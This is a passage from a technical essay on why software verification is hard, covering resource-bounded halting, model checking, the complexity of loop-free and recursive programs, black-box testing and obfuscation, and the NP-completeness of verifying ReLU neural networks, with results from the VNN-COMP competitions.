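But a linear bounded automaton's memory grows with its input, and this makes some questions about all inputs undecidable again. For example, no algorithm can tell, for every such automaton, whether it accepts any input at all. Given a Turing machine M, one can build an automaton that accepts an input exactly when that input is a complete record of a halting run of M, like the table in the proof of Trakhtenbrot's theorem. The automaton needs only the memory the record occupies to check it. Such a record exists only if M halts, so an algorithm that could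 tell whether the automaton accepts any input could also tell whether M halts.

### The three halting problems compared

| | No limit on time or memory | At most t steps, with t in binary | At most n bits of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an algorithm can do | Confirm every case of halting | Answer every instance in about t log t steps | Answer every instance using about 2n bits |
| What no algorithm can do | Answer every instance correctly | Answer every instance correctly in polynomial time | The same, if P differs from PSPACE |
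| Unproved assumptions | None | None | P differs from PSPACE |
| Where a method fails or is slow | On a program built around it | On a program built around it, with a clock | On infinitely many instances, if P differs from PSPACE |

None of these results implies that a particular machine is hard to analyse. PSPACE-completeness, like the halting theorem, is strictly a statement about an infinite family of machines, although people sometimes dismiss the halting theorem because real computers are finite and then cite PSPACE-completeness as the limit that applies to them. For the machines with exactly 400 bits of memory, a table of the right answers exists, although it would be far too large to build. The clock argument is unusual because it gives a definite result for a specific number of steps, such as a trillion.

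### Is a real computer a finite-state machine?

A finite-state machine has a fixed, finite set of configurations. A working computer sealed in a box with all its disks fits this definition. But real computers connect to the outside, which makes it less obvious what to count as the machine.

If the owner of a computer adds a disk whenever the old ones fill up, the computer has something much like Turing's tape, since only a finite part of that tape is in use at any time. But the supply of disks is limited. Lloyd estimates that the matter in the observable universe could hold about 10⁹⁰ bits, or 10¹²⁰ if gravity can store information too. A machine with 10⁹⁰ bits of memory has finitely many configurations, but too many for anyone to learn anything about it by going through them. If a program never comes near the machine's memory limit, a model with unlimited memory describes it as accurately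 as one with finite memory and is usually simpler.

On a network, the computer's next configuration depends on the messages it receives. We can still determine whether some sequence of messages would make it halt by searching for a path through its configurations. A computer with n bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ of them, and Walter Savitch showed in 1970 that a deterministic machine can do this search with about n² bits of memory. Whether the computer will actually halt depends on the larger system, including the other computers and the people who use them.

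Physical quantities such as voltage seem to vary continuously, which might give even a small device infinitely many configurations. In quantum mechanics, however, a system with limited energy and volume has only a limited number of distinguishable states, and Lloyd uses this fact to count bits. It is a separate question whether a Turing machine can reproduce everything that physical systems do. The claim that it can is the *physical Church–Turing thesis*, and Copeland and Shagrir, in *The Church-Turing Thesis*, distinguish three versions of it:

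- The modest version is that a Turing machine can compute every function that a physical computing system computes.
- The bold version, in its best-known form, is that a Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system as accurately as one likes.
- The super-bold version is that a Turing machine can calculate every physical aspect of the behaviour of any physical system, including idealised systems.

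Copeland and Shagrir conclude that nobody yet knows whether any of the three is true. They know of no evidence that the super-bold version fails in our universe, but they describe theoretical models in which it does. One of these comes from Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf (2015), who studied the spectral gap, the difference in energy between a material's lowest level and the next one. They proved that no algorithm can always tell, from a description of the forces between neighbouring atoms, whether a material has a gap. The proof encodes the halting problem in an infinite lattice of atoms.

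The difficulty remains for finite lattices if their size has no limit. A lattice may look gapless until it reaches a certain size and then develop a gap, and no algorithm can compute that size in general. Cubitt and colleagues acknowledge that their model is highly artificial.

If the modest version were false, it would matter more for verification, because someone might be able to build a verifier more powerful than any Turing machine. István Németi and his collaborators have proposed a design that uses a rotating black hole. A computer on Earth runs program M and sends a signal if M halts. An observer travels into the black hole on a path where Earth's whole endless future passes within a finite time on the observer's clock. If no signal has arrived by the end of that time, M never halts. Németi's group maintains that the design is consistent with accepted physics, but Copeland and Shagrir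 call the suggestion that people might one day build such a machine highly controversial. The computer on Earth would need unlimited time and memory to run M without limit. If its memory were fixed, halting would be decidable without the black hole.

The *extended Church–Turing thesis* holds that an ordinary computer that can toss coins can simulate any reasonable computing device with at most a polynomial slowdown. Quantum computers may be a counterexample, because Peter Shor's quantum algorithm factors whole numbers in polynomial time and nobody knows an ordinary algorithm that does. But quantum computers offer little hope for verification in general, because the problems they can solve in polynomial time are all in PSPACE, and nobody has found a fast quantum algorithm for an NP-complete problem. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson (2011) defends the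 assumption that no physical device can solve NP-complete problems in polynomial time. This claim is stronger than P ≠ NP, because it covers every kind of computer that the laws of physics permit.

### Does the exponential matter more than the infinite?

Aaronson argues that the line between polynomial and exponential resource use matters more than the one between computable and uncomputable. Almost all the problems people want to solve are computable, so computability rarely determines which ones they can solve. He also treats the gap between polynomial and exponential as a difference in kind because it is so large, like the difference between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book.

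One of his main examples is a 1956 letter from Kurt Gödel to John von Neumann. Church and Turing had shown that no procedure can settle every mathematical statement. Gödel asked about the more limited problem of deciding whether a given statement has a proof of at most n symbols. This problem is decidable because a machine can check every string up to that length, but for n = 1000 there are already at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings. Gödel observed that if a machine could solve the problem in about n or n² steps, it could take over mathematicians' work on yes-or-no questions. They would choose n so large that, if the machine found no proof, there would be no point in thinking about the statement further.

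The undecidability theorems therefore left open whether Hilbert's aim was hopeless in practice. That depends on whether P equals NP, and so does much of verification. With a fast enough search for proofs of up to a million symbols, one could verify every program that has a safety proof of that length, despite the halting theorem. Gödel also saw that a diagonal argument helps little here. In his letter to von Neumann, quoted in *Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard*, he wrote that it seemed to yield only a lower limit on the search time, proportional to the proof length n.

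Aaronson considers several objections to relying on complexity theory. One is that growth rates describe what happens as the input size n increases without limit, and may be misleading for the sizes people care about. His example is an algorithm that takes 1.00000001ⁿ steps, which is exponential but would be much faster in practice than one that takes n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps. The polynomial algorithm would become faster only for inputs longer than about thirty trillion symbols. Other objections are that conjectures such as P ≠ NP remain unproved, and that the worst case may not be representative.

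His reply is largely empirical. Algorithms with such odd running times rarely turn up, and modern cryptography relies on problems that seem hard on average as well as in the worst case. He accepts that nobody has properly explained why polynomial time matches practical usefulness so often, and that the time and memory a computation needs are irrelevant to some questions. For example, whether a machine halts is a definite fact, even if it halts only after more steps than anyone could run.

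The reply is a reasonable defence of the polynomial line, but computability also matters to verification because programmers often make proofs easier by ignoring the limit on memory. To prove that a sorting routine works, one can show that it handles a list of one item, and that if it handles lists of k items, it also handles lists of k + 1. This proof may take a page, and it applies to every machine with enough memory to run the routine. Checking every configuration of one particular machine would take longer than the universe has existed, and the result would cover only that machine. It is therefore often more practical to assume unlimited memory, even though no real machine has it, and under that assumption the halting theorem applies in full.

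## Why short programs can be hard to analyse

A machine with a few hundred bits of memory has more configurations than anyone could go through, but its program may fit on a page. Complexity theorists have studied whether a verifier that is given only the program can analyse it with an amount of work roughly proportional to the program's length. They have studied this most closely for *model checking*, the automatic verification of systems that they describe as graphs.

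### Checking a graph of states

In model checking, each node of the graph is a state of the system, and arrows lead from each state to every state that can come next. A state has several arrows leading out of it if the next step depends on an input or on which of two processes runs first.

The simplest specification is that the system never enters a bad state. An algorithm can start from the initial state, follow every arrow and mark each state it reaches. It handles each state and arrow once, so its running time is proportional to the size of the graph.

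Richer specifications need a *temporal logic*, a language for statements about what happens over time. Amir Pnueli introduced temporal logic to computer science in 1977. Two common versions are linear temporal logic (LTL) and computation tree logic (CTL). LTL describes single runs, as in "every request eventually gets a reply", and the specification must hold on every run. CTL can describe the choices open at each state, as in "from every state the system can reach, some sequence of steps leads back to the start".

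In the 1980s Edmund Clarke, Allen Emerson and Joseph Sifakis invented algorithms that check such formulas automatically. Let |S| be the size of the graph and |φ| the length of the formula. *Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard* gives these bounds:

- For CTL, the time is proportional to |φ| · |S|. The algorithm works through the parts of the formula from the smallest upwards, and for each part it marks the states where that part is true.
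- For LTL, the time is |S| multiplied by a factor that is exponential in |φ|. The algorithm builds a small machine that recognises runs violating the formula, combines it with the graph, and searches for a run that the machine accepts. The machine can be exponentially larger than the formula.

The time needed for LTL model checking grows exponentially with the length of the formula, but this rarely matters in practice. Demri, Laroussinie and Schnoebelen (2005), in *A Parametric Analysis of the State-Explosion Problem in Model Checking*, note that the formulas people write are short and the graphs are huge, which is why researchers often describe LTL model checking as taking time linear in the size of the graph.

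### State explosion

Linear time is only fast if the graph is small, and engineers almost never write the graph out. They describe a system as several components that run side by side, and the graph has a state for every combination of the components' states. Ten components with ten states each take a hundred states to describe, but together they can have ten billion. In general, k components with a total size of n can produce about nᵏ combined states. Each additional true-or-false variable can also double the size of the graph. This growth is called the *state-explosion problem*.

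There was some reason to think that a clever algorithm could avoid this difficulty. Descriptions of 1,000 bits can specify at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰ different graphs, a tiny fraction of all the graphs with, say, 2¹⁰⁰ states. The graphs that come from short programs are therefore very unusual, which might make them easy to check. Philippe Schnoebelen, quoted in *Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard*, saw nothing in complexity theory that ruled this out in advance.

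But checking a graph given as a program is PSPACE-complete, like halting with bounded memory, so no method is fast for all such graphs unless P equals PSPACE. Schnoebelen adds that researchers have found the same for many particular problems, and he calls it an empirical fact that graphs with short descriptions are no easier to check than others.

Storing the states more compactly doesn't solve the problem either. Many tools represent sets of states as binary decision diagrams (BDDs), which merge the parts that states have in common, but engineers found that these diagrams sometimes grow exponentially. According to *The size of BDDs and other data structures*, no data structure that allows a quick check of whether a given state is in the set stays polynomial in size for all systems and all formulas. This too can only hold if P differs from PSPACE. If they were equal, the program and the formula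 would together be a small data structure that allows such a check.

### Seven functions without a loop

Here is an example from *Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard*, in slightly different notation, with 1 for true and 0 for false:

```
A()                 = B(1) and B(0)
B(a)                = C(a, 1) or C(a, 0)
C(a, b)             = D(a, b, 1) and D(a, b, 0)
D(a, b, c)          = E(a, b, c, 1) or E(a, b, c, 0)
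E(a, b, c, d)       = F(a, b, c, d, 1) and F(a, b, c, d, 0)
F(a, b, c, d, e)    = X(a, b, c, d, e, 1) or X(a, b, c, d, e, 0)
X(a, b, c, d, e, f) = ((a and b) or c) and (not d) and (e or f)
```

The program has no loops and no recursion, meaning that no function calls itself, directly or through others. It also reads no input. The only question is whether A returns true or false.

The last line is the formula we used earlier as an instance of SAT, where the question was whether some choice of the six values makes it true. The other six lines test a more complicated condition. A returns true exactly if, for every a, there is a b such that, for every c, there is a d such that, for every e, there is an f that makes the formula true.

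One can think of this as a game in which one player picks a, c and e, trying to make the formula false, and the opponent picks b, d and f, trying to make it true. They move in alphabetical order, and A returns true if the opponent can always win. Here A returns false, because the first player can win by setting a and c to false, which makes "(a and b) or c" false whatever b is.

A reader can spot this in a minute, but a computer that evaluates every call makes 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 64 = 127 calls. A program of the same form with 100 variables has 101 lines and makes about 2.5 × 10³⁰ calls. At 10¹⁸ calls a second, running it would take about 80,000 years.

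It is PSPACE-complete to decide whether a formula with alternating "for every" and "there is" is true. Any such formula can be written as a program of this form, with one line per variable and one for the formula itself. So predicting the output of these programs is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE. The simple programs in the earlier table of complexity classes had no function calls, and running one on a given input took no more steps than it had lines. With function calls, a run can be exponentially longer than the program's text.

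*Analysis of Boolean Programs* (Godefroid and Yannakakis, 2016) proves this for loop-free programs in general and also shows that the problem is no harder than PSPACE. The PSPACE limit holds because the computer only has to remember one chain of unfinished calls at a time, and without recursion that chain is never longer than the number of functions.

Their other results show that long runs alone don't make a program hard to analyse. A program with functions but no variables or arguments can have runs exponentially longer than its text, yet checking it against an LTL formula takes time linear in the length of the text. Each function has the same possible behaviours at every call, so analysing it once is enough.

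Arguments don't make a program hard to analyse either, if there are few of them. Suppose each function exchanges at most three bits with the rest of the program. An analyser can start with the functions that call no others, run each on every possible input (at most eight), and record the results in a table. It can then analyse the functions that call them, using the tables instead of making the calls. This takes polynomial time for loop-free programs with no outside input, as it would for any other fixed number of bits. But in the 100-variable version of the seven functions, the table for X would need 2¹⁰⁰ rows.

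### Correct parts and the whole they make

Verifying each part of a program separately can fail to verify the whole, even though programmers usually deal with complexity by dividing a program into parts. In the Goldbach program described earlier, it is easy to verify that the function prime(k) returns "yes" exactly when k is prime, for every k from 2 upwards. The rest of the program is a loop, a subtraction and two calls to prime, but nobody can prove that the program never crashes.

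*Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard* argues that Goldbach's conjecture is only how we know that the program is hard to verify. If Goldbach had never written it down, the same lines might still appear in someone's code, and nothing about them would look alarming. I think this is a good answer to the objection that the example is a trick because somebody deliberately hid a famous problem of number theory in the code. But a single program can't show how often code is this hard to verify.

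Demri and colleagues obtained a more general result when they asked whether systems with few components are easier to check. In one sense they are, because for any fixed number k of components with n states each, the combined graph has about nᵏ states, which is polynomial in n. But the exponent grows with k, so ten components with 1,000 states each give a graph of about 10³⁰ states.

A running time of f(k) · nᶜ is much better. Here f can be any computable function, even an exponential one, but the exponent c stays the same for every k. For example, 2ᵏ · n² is only about a billion for the same k and n. Problems that can be solved in this kind of time are called *fixed-parameter tractable*. They include some NP-complete problems, such as finding k points in a network that together touch all its links. If model checking were fixed-parameter tractable, one could verify systems of large components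 as long as there were only a few of them.

Demri and colleagues show that there is very probably no f(k) · nᶜ algorithm for deciding whether a system of k components can reach a certain state. They use k + 2 components to imitate a Turing machine with k squares of tape. Each square has a component that stores its symbol, and the other two components store the machine's internal state and the position of its head. At each step, all the components move together according to one of the machine's rules. The system can then reach a certain state exactly when the Turing machine accepts using only k squares, and complexity theorists have strong reasons to think that no f(k) · nᶜ algorithm can decide whether it does.

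The result holds even if each component is deterministic, if only two components interact at a time, or if components exchange only two kinds of signal.

For reachability, this depends on the unproved assumption that certain classes of problems, known as the W-hierarchy, don't collapse into one. No such assumption is needed for the harder task of checking whether two systems are *bisimilar*, meaning that each can match every move of the other, step by step, for ever. Demri and colleagues prove that checking this for systems of k components is complete for a class called XP, which is known to contain problems that are not fixed-parameter tractable. So no f(k) · nᶜ algorithm for bisimilarity exists.

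*Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard* concludes that "correctness does not decompose". This is true of methods that have to work for arbitrary components, but dividing a program into parts can still help because programmers can choose the parts. If the rest of a program relies only on the fact that a routine sorts its list, that fact is all one needs to prove about the routine. The Goldbach program is hard to analyse because its safety depends on how the primes are distributed, which the specification of `prime` doesn't cover.

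### From loop-free code to recursive threads

How hard a program is to verify depends heavily on what the programming language allows. The table shows how hard it is to decide whether a program can never reach a given line.

| What the program may contain | Difficulty | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An input of fixed size and function calls nested to a fixed depth, but no loops or recursion | coNP-complete | Each run is short, but n input bits give 2ⁿ possible inputs |
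| Function calls nested to any depth, but no loops or recursion | PSPACE-complete | A run can be exponentially longer than the text |
| Loops and a fixed number of bits of memory | PSPACE-complete | n bits give 2ⁿ configurations |
| True-or-false variables and recursion | EXPTIME-complete | The list of unfinished calls can grow without limit |
| Two recursive threads that communicate | Undecidable | Together the threads can imitate a Turing machine |

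The first four rows come from Godefroid and Yannakakis. For the first row, they consider the opposite question, whether the program can reach the line, which is NP-complete. The last row comes from *Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard*.

The programs in the fourth row are *Boolean programs*. Microsoft's SLAM project used them to verify Windows device drivers, translating each driver from C into a Boolean program with the same functions and order of execution. Its variables record facts about the driver's data, such as whether a certain number is greater than zero.

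When a recursive function calls itself, the computer stores the unfinished call on a *stack*, a list that it can only extend or shorten at one end. If the stack has no limit, a Boolean program has infinitely many configurations. The question is still decidable, because an algorithm can answer it without tracking the whole stack. The algorithm makes a table that shows, for each function and each combination of values at the start of a call, which values are possible at the end. It fills in the table step by step, using the existing entries for the functions that get called, and stops when it finds nothing new. The table has at most exponentially many entries, so the method takes exponential time.

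No method can be much faster on every Boolean program. In the game written as seven functions, each move needs its own function, so the length of the program limits the number of moves. With recursion, a function can call itself for the next move, and the game can last for exponentially many moves. Deciding who wins such games is EXPTIME-complete. P and EXPTIME are provably different, so the limit in the fourth row doesn't depend on any conjecture. Checking CTL formulas is harder still, and takes doubly exponential time in the worst case for recursive Boolean programs in which several next steps may be possible.

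Unlimited memory doesn't always make verification undecidable, but it does if the program can use the memory freely, and a second stack is enough for that. A program with two threads, each with its own unlimited stack, can simulate a Turing machine. The first thread's stack holds the part of the tape to the left of the head, and the second thread's stack holds the part to the right. To move the head one square to the right, the second thread takes a symbol off its stack and sends it to the first thread, which puts it on its own stack. On a real computer both stacks have a maximum size, so verification is decidable in principle.

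*Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard* sums up these results in an informal theorem: no generally useful programming language makes every program feasible to verify. Stephen Bellantoni and Stephen Cook invented a language in which every program runs in polynomial time. That limits the length of each run, but a verifier still has to consider every input. The theorem concerns all programs and all specifications, so tools can still work well on many of the programs people write.

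### Testing without the code

If analysing code is so hard, how much does one gain from having the code? Suppose a program reads n bits and outputs 0 or 1, and the specification is that it never outputs 1. A tester can run the program on any input but can't see the code.

A tester who has tried every n-bit input except one and seen only zeros still doesn't know whether the program outputs 1 on the last input, so being certain takes 2ⁿ runs. Choosing inputs at random doesn't help much. If the program outputs 1 on only one 64-bit input, a million random tests have about one chance in twenty trillion of finding it. A quantum computer that could run the program on many inputs in superposition would need about 2ⁿᐟ² runs, which is roughly four billion for 64-bit inputs.

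These limits are proved without assumptions such as P ≠ NP. *Does Looking Inside a Circuit Help?* (Impagliazzo, Kabanets and colleagues, 2017) compares them with what is known about analysts who do have the code. The paper studies Boolean circuits, which are networks of "and", "or" and "not" gates without loops. Deciding whether a given circuit ever outputs 1 is a version of SAT, and nobody has proved a significant limit on how fast this can be done. There may be a fast way to find an input that makes the circuit output 1 by looking at the gates, though few researchers expect one.

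### Finite versions of Rice's theorem

By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide any non-trivial property of what programs compute. Bernd Borchert and Frank Stephan looked for a similar theorem about circuits. A circuit always produces an output, so every property of what it computes is decidable, and the theorem would have to show that deciding these properties is intractable.

They considered *counting properties*, which depend only on how many inputs the circuit accepts (outputs 1 on). Examples are "accepts no input", "accepts exactly five inputs" and "accepts an odd number of inputs".

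A fast method for telling whether a circuit accepts exactly five inputs could also be used to tell whether a circuit C, known to accept at most one input, accepts any. To do this, one builds a new circuit with an extra input bit. When that bit is 0, the new circuit does the same as C, and when it is 1, the new circuit accepts exactly four combinations of the other bits. The new circuit therefore accepts five inputs if C accepts one, and four if C accepts none.

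This works for any counting property that some numbers have and others lack, because there must be two neighbouring numbers where only one has the property. A fast method for deciding any such property would therefore give a fast method for every problem in UP, the class of NP problems where every "yes" has exactly one short piece of evidence. Borchert and Stephan proved this, and Hemaspaandra and Rothe extended it in *A Second Step Towards Complexity-Theoretic Analogs of Rice's Theorem* to problems where every "yes" has at most a fixed number of pieces of evidence.

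UP may be much smaller than NP, but a randomised reduction connects the two. Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani found a way to randomly alter any circuit so that it accepts nothing if the original accepted nothing, and has a reasonable chance of accepting exactly one input if the original accepted any. So unless SAT has a fast randomised method, no non-trivial counting property can be decided quickly for all circuits.

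Hemaspaandra and Rothe also asked whether counting properties are as hard as a larger class called SPP. In an SPP problem, the amount of evidence for a "yes" is exactly one more than a known number when the answer is yes, and equal to that number when the answer is no. Hemaspaandra and Rothe showed that if every non-trivial counting property were this hard, all of SPP could be solved in polynomial time with the help of a solver for NP, which researchers think unlikely. A counting property is this hard if one can quickly construct ever larger numbers that have the property and ever larger numbers that lack it.

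Most specifications aren't counting properties, because it matters which inputs a program accepts as well as how many. Some non-trivial properties of circuits are also easy to check. For example, you can find out whether a circuit gives the same output on all zeros as on all ones by running it twice. A finite version of Rice's theorem that covers every property has to make an exception for cases like this.

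### Is there more to learn from the code than from running it?

In *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, Barak, Goldreich and colleagues conjectured what they called a scaled-down Rice's theorem. If they are right, whenever a randomised algorithm can decide a property of what a circuit computes in polynomial time by reading the circuit, another can decide it in polynomial time without reading the circuit. The second algorithm runs the circuit on inputs of its choice and knows only roughly how large it is. Impagliazzo and colleagues call this conjecture the *black-box hypothesis*.

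The conjecture is connected with obfuscation, which means rewriting a program so that it still works but nobody can understand it. The conjecture would be true if every circuit could be scrambled so thoroughly that having its code was no more useful than being able to run it. Barak and colleagues proved that no method can scramble every program this thoroughly.

The idea behind the proof involves two programs. Program C outputs a secret number when it receives a secret password, and zero otherwise. Program D takes the text of another program, runs it on the password, and reports whether the secret number comes out. Anyone who has the text of C, however scrambled, can give it to D and get a "yes". Someone who can only run C has no text to give to D and, unless they guess the password, can't tell C from a program that always outputs zero.

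This shows that a program's code can be more useful than any practical number of test runs. It doesn't refute the conjecture, because the conjecture is about properties that an algorithm can decide for every circuit, not just for specially built ones. Barak and colleagues refuted a stronger conjecture, which also covers methods that only have to be right about circuits of a certain kind. Their refutation assumes the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Much of cryptography depends on these functions. Cryptographic assumptions also imply that nobody can efficiently find some flaws in learned models.

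The full conjecture was still open in 2017, when Impagliazzo and colleagues explained why it is hard to prove or disprove. A tester without the code needs about 2ⁿ runs to find out whether a circuit ever outputs 1. If the conjecture is true, no fast method can find this out from the code either. A fast method for SAT could, so the conjecture implies P ≠ NP, and proving it is at least as hard as proving P ≠ NP.

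If SAT has a fast algorithm, the black-box hypothesis is false for the same reason. Impagliazzo and colleagues conjecture the converse, that the hypothesis is false only if SAT on circuits has a reasonably fast algorithm. They have proved this for certain ways the hypothesis might fail.

The proof resembles the argument about exactly five inputs. Suppose a fast method can decide some property from the code, and the property is very sensitive at some function f with a small circuit, meaning that there are many inputs where changing f's output on that input alone would change whether f has the property. To find out whether a circuit C accepts anything, we first alter it, as Valiant and Vazirani did, so that if it accepts any inputs, it probably accepts only one. We then move that input to a random place and build a circuit that computes f but gives the opposite output wherever the altered C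 accepts. If C accepts nothing, this new circuit still computes f. Otherwise, it probably differs from f on a single input, and there is some chance that this difference changes whether it has the property, which the fast method would detect.

When the property is sensitive at a large share of the inputs, a few repetitions are enough. When the share is small, a known technique for raising the chance of success still gives circuits that solve SAT for n inputs and whose size is 2 to a power that grows more slowly than n. Most researchers doubt that such circuits exist. The result covers all counting properties, but a property without such a sensitive function could still refute the hypothesis without making SAT easier.

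Even if the black-box hypothesis is true, programmers have good reason to read code, because the hypothesis is about methods that work for every circuit, including circuits that nobody designed to be understood.

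## How hard it is to verify neural networks and AI agents

A trained neural network is a large circuit that nobody designed to be understood. Its behaviour depends on its weights, numbers that a training procedure adjusts until the network's outputs are good enough. There may be billions of weights, with no comments or documentation to explain them.

The standard verification question is whether every input in a given region leads to a safe output. For an image classifier, the region might contain every picture in which no pixel differs from a given photograph by more than one step on the usual 256-step brightness scale. The safe output is the photograph's correct label, and a classifier that gives this label to every picture in the region has *local robustness* there. For a network that advises pilots how to avoid collisions, the region might be a range of distances, angles and speeds, and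 the unsafe outputs might be turns towards the other aircraft.

### A logical formula as a neural network

A network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by weights, adds the products and a constant, and applies a simple function to the sum. A common choice is the *rectified linear unit*, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

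With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can evaluate the clause "a or b or not c":

```
1 - ReLU(1 - a - b - (1 - c))
```

The clause is false only if a and b are 0 and c is 1, in which case the ReLU receives 1 and the result is 0. In the other seven cases, the ReLU receives zero or a negative number, so the result is 1. A formula that joins m such clauses with "and" is true exactly when their results add up to m. SAT restricted to such formulas is called 3-SAT, and it is also NP-complete.

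A network also accepts inputs such as ½, which mean neither true nor false, so the construction has to exclude them. The sum ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) is the distance between x and ½. It is ½ when x is 0 or 1 and smaller for any x in between. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) adds up these distances for all n variables and subtracts 1 for every false clause. The total can reach n/2 only if every variable is exactly 0 or 1 and every clause is true. A fast method for telling whether a network can reach a given output would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly. The network needs only one layer of 2n + m ReLUs, where m is the number of clauses, so a formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses needs 600.

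Guy Katz and colleagues had announced in 2017 that the problem is NP-complete, but Sälzer and Lange found mistakes in both halves of the proof. Katz and colleagues tried to exclude intermediate values of x by requiring ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x + ε − 1) to lie between 0 and ε, for some small number ε. They believed that only values of x close to 0 or 1 would pass, but every x from 0 to 1 does. Setting all the variables to ½ makes every clause equal 1, so every formula would have counted as satisfiable. Katz's group repaired this in a later version.

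The other mistake was in the argument that the problem is in NP, which requires short evidence that can be checked quickly. One can check an unsafe input by running the network on it, but inputs are real numbers, and Katz and colleagues had not shown that one can always write down an unsafe input in a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead use a list that records whether each ReLU is active (passing its input on) or inactive (giving zero). Once the list is fixed, everything the network does is linear. Linear programming, which solves systems of linear inequalities in polynomial time, can then find an unsafe input or show that none exists for that list. The same argument supplies the missing limit on the number of digits.

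Finding an unsafe input is NP-complete, and verification, which means showing that there is none, is coNP-complete, the same class as verifying simple programs without loops. Sälzer and Lange also show that finding an unsafe input remains NP-hard even for very plain networks, in which every weight and constant is zero, one fixed positive number or one fixed negative number. It can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit.

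### Branch and bound

If each of k ReLUs can be either active or inactive, there are up to 2ᵏ cases, and linear programming can settle each one. For k = 100, that is about 10³⁰ cases. Most leading verifiers use a method called *branch and bound* to try to avoid checking them all.

The verifier begins by calculating the range of numbers each unit can receive. If two inputs a and b lie between 0 and 1, a ReLU that receives a + b + 1 is active everywhere in the region, and one that receives a − b − 2 is inactive everywhere. Only units whose range includes both positive and negative numbers are unsettled, so their number, k, may be much smaller than the number of units in the network. k also tends to be smaller when the region is smaller, which is one reason researchers verify small changes to a photograph rather than all possible photographs.

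A network small enough to verify by hand takes an input x between −1 and 1 and outputs ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and the requirement is that the output never exceeds 1.5. Each ReLU can be active or inactive depending on x, and each can be as large as 1. Adding these maximums gives an upper bound of 2, which is too high to prove the requirement. The verifier can get a tighter bound by branching on the sign of x. If x ≥ 0, the second ReLU is 0 and the output is x, which is at most 1. If x < 0, the first ReLU is 0 and the output is −x, which is also at most 1. Two ReLUs that can each be active or inactive could have required four cases, but two are enough here.

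A tighter bound makes even this branching unnecessary. On this range, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. Adding the two bounds cancels x, so the output is at most 1.

Verifiers calculate linear bounds like these for every layer of a large network. If the bounds show that all outputs are safe, the verifier closes the case. Otherwise, it picks an unsettled unit, splits the case in two and calculates tighter bounds for each half. If 100 units are unsettled and a case closes after ten splits, the verifier has dealt with up to 2⁹⁰ combinations at once. At worst, no case closes early and the verifier has to check all 2ᵏ combinations for k unsettled units. Better bounds can change which networks take this long, but they can't give a polynomial-time method for all networks unless P equals NP.

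### What verifiers could do in 2026

Developers compare their verifiers every year at the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, VNN-COMP. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports that 8 teams competed on 16 sets of problems in the main track. The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 24 sets, with 3,373 problems in total. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them (94%), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182 others, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026). The table shows its results on some of the sets.

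| Networks | Parameters | Property | Time limit per problem | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | Advice is acceptable throughout a range of situations | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| 3-SAT formulas written as networks | 100 to 35,000 | No input satisfies the formula | About 100 seconds | 100 of 100 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Label survives small changes to the pixels | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |
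| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Label survives small changes to the pixels | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
| Image classifier (VGGNet-16) | 138 million | Label survives changes to between one pixel and all of them | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |

The aircraft problems originally took between seconds and days, and some never finished. α,β-CROWN now solves many of them in about two seconds. Four tools solved every instance in the 3-SAT set, whose formulas have up to 100 variables. This is perhaps the clearest sign that the worst case need not be typical. However, the formulas were random, and someone trying to defeat the tools could look for harder ones.

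A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The verifier α,β-CROWN solved every problem about a network with 138 million parameters, but only three fifths of the problems about transformers with fewer than 80,000. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, multiply and divide quantities that depend on the input, and these operations are harder to bound than ReLUs.

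One competitor, SuperSimple, looks for counterexamples and then calculates linear bounds, but never branches. It found 1,007 counterexamples, compared with the winner's 1,182, but only 544 proofs, compared with the winner's 1,982. The winner has other advantages, such as support for more kinds of network, but the larger gap in proofs suggests that most of the extra work goes into showing that no counterexample exists.

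The overall figure of 94% depends heavily on which problems people submitted. The CIFAR-100 set, for example, leaves out images that an older method could verify easily. Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on a less selective set of 60,000 robustness questions, and it failed to finish 5% of them within the limit of 1,000 seconds each.

Those 60,000 questions concerned networks trained to be easier to verify, and such training lowers accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, one such network labelled 83.5% of the pictures correctly. For 66% of the pictures, α,β-CROWN could prove that the label was correct and would stay the same if each pixel's brightness changed by up to two steps. For changes of up to eight steps, a similar network labelled 57% correctly, and the proofs covered 35%. Networks trained in the ordinary way label well over 90% of these pictures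 correctly, but without any proofs.

Verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN gave one such answer. Wrong claims of safety are harder to catch, because tools don't yet have to submit proofs. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported that all 200 properties held, while no other tool could prove more than 123. ACT may have been right, but it gave ten wrong answers on other sets. Ladner and colleagues also warn that the vision transformer set may fail to expose unsound verifiers, because the people who prepared it had removed most images with known counterexamples.

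### Exact numbers and recurrent networks

The networks in the competition compute their output in a fixed number of steps. A *recurrent* network reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a few numbers in memory between items. If the length of the sequence is fixed, a verifier can copy the network once for each item and treat the copies as one large ordinary network. If the length has no limit, how hard it is to verify the network depends on how precisely it can store numbers.

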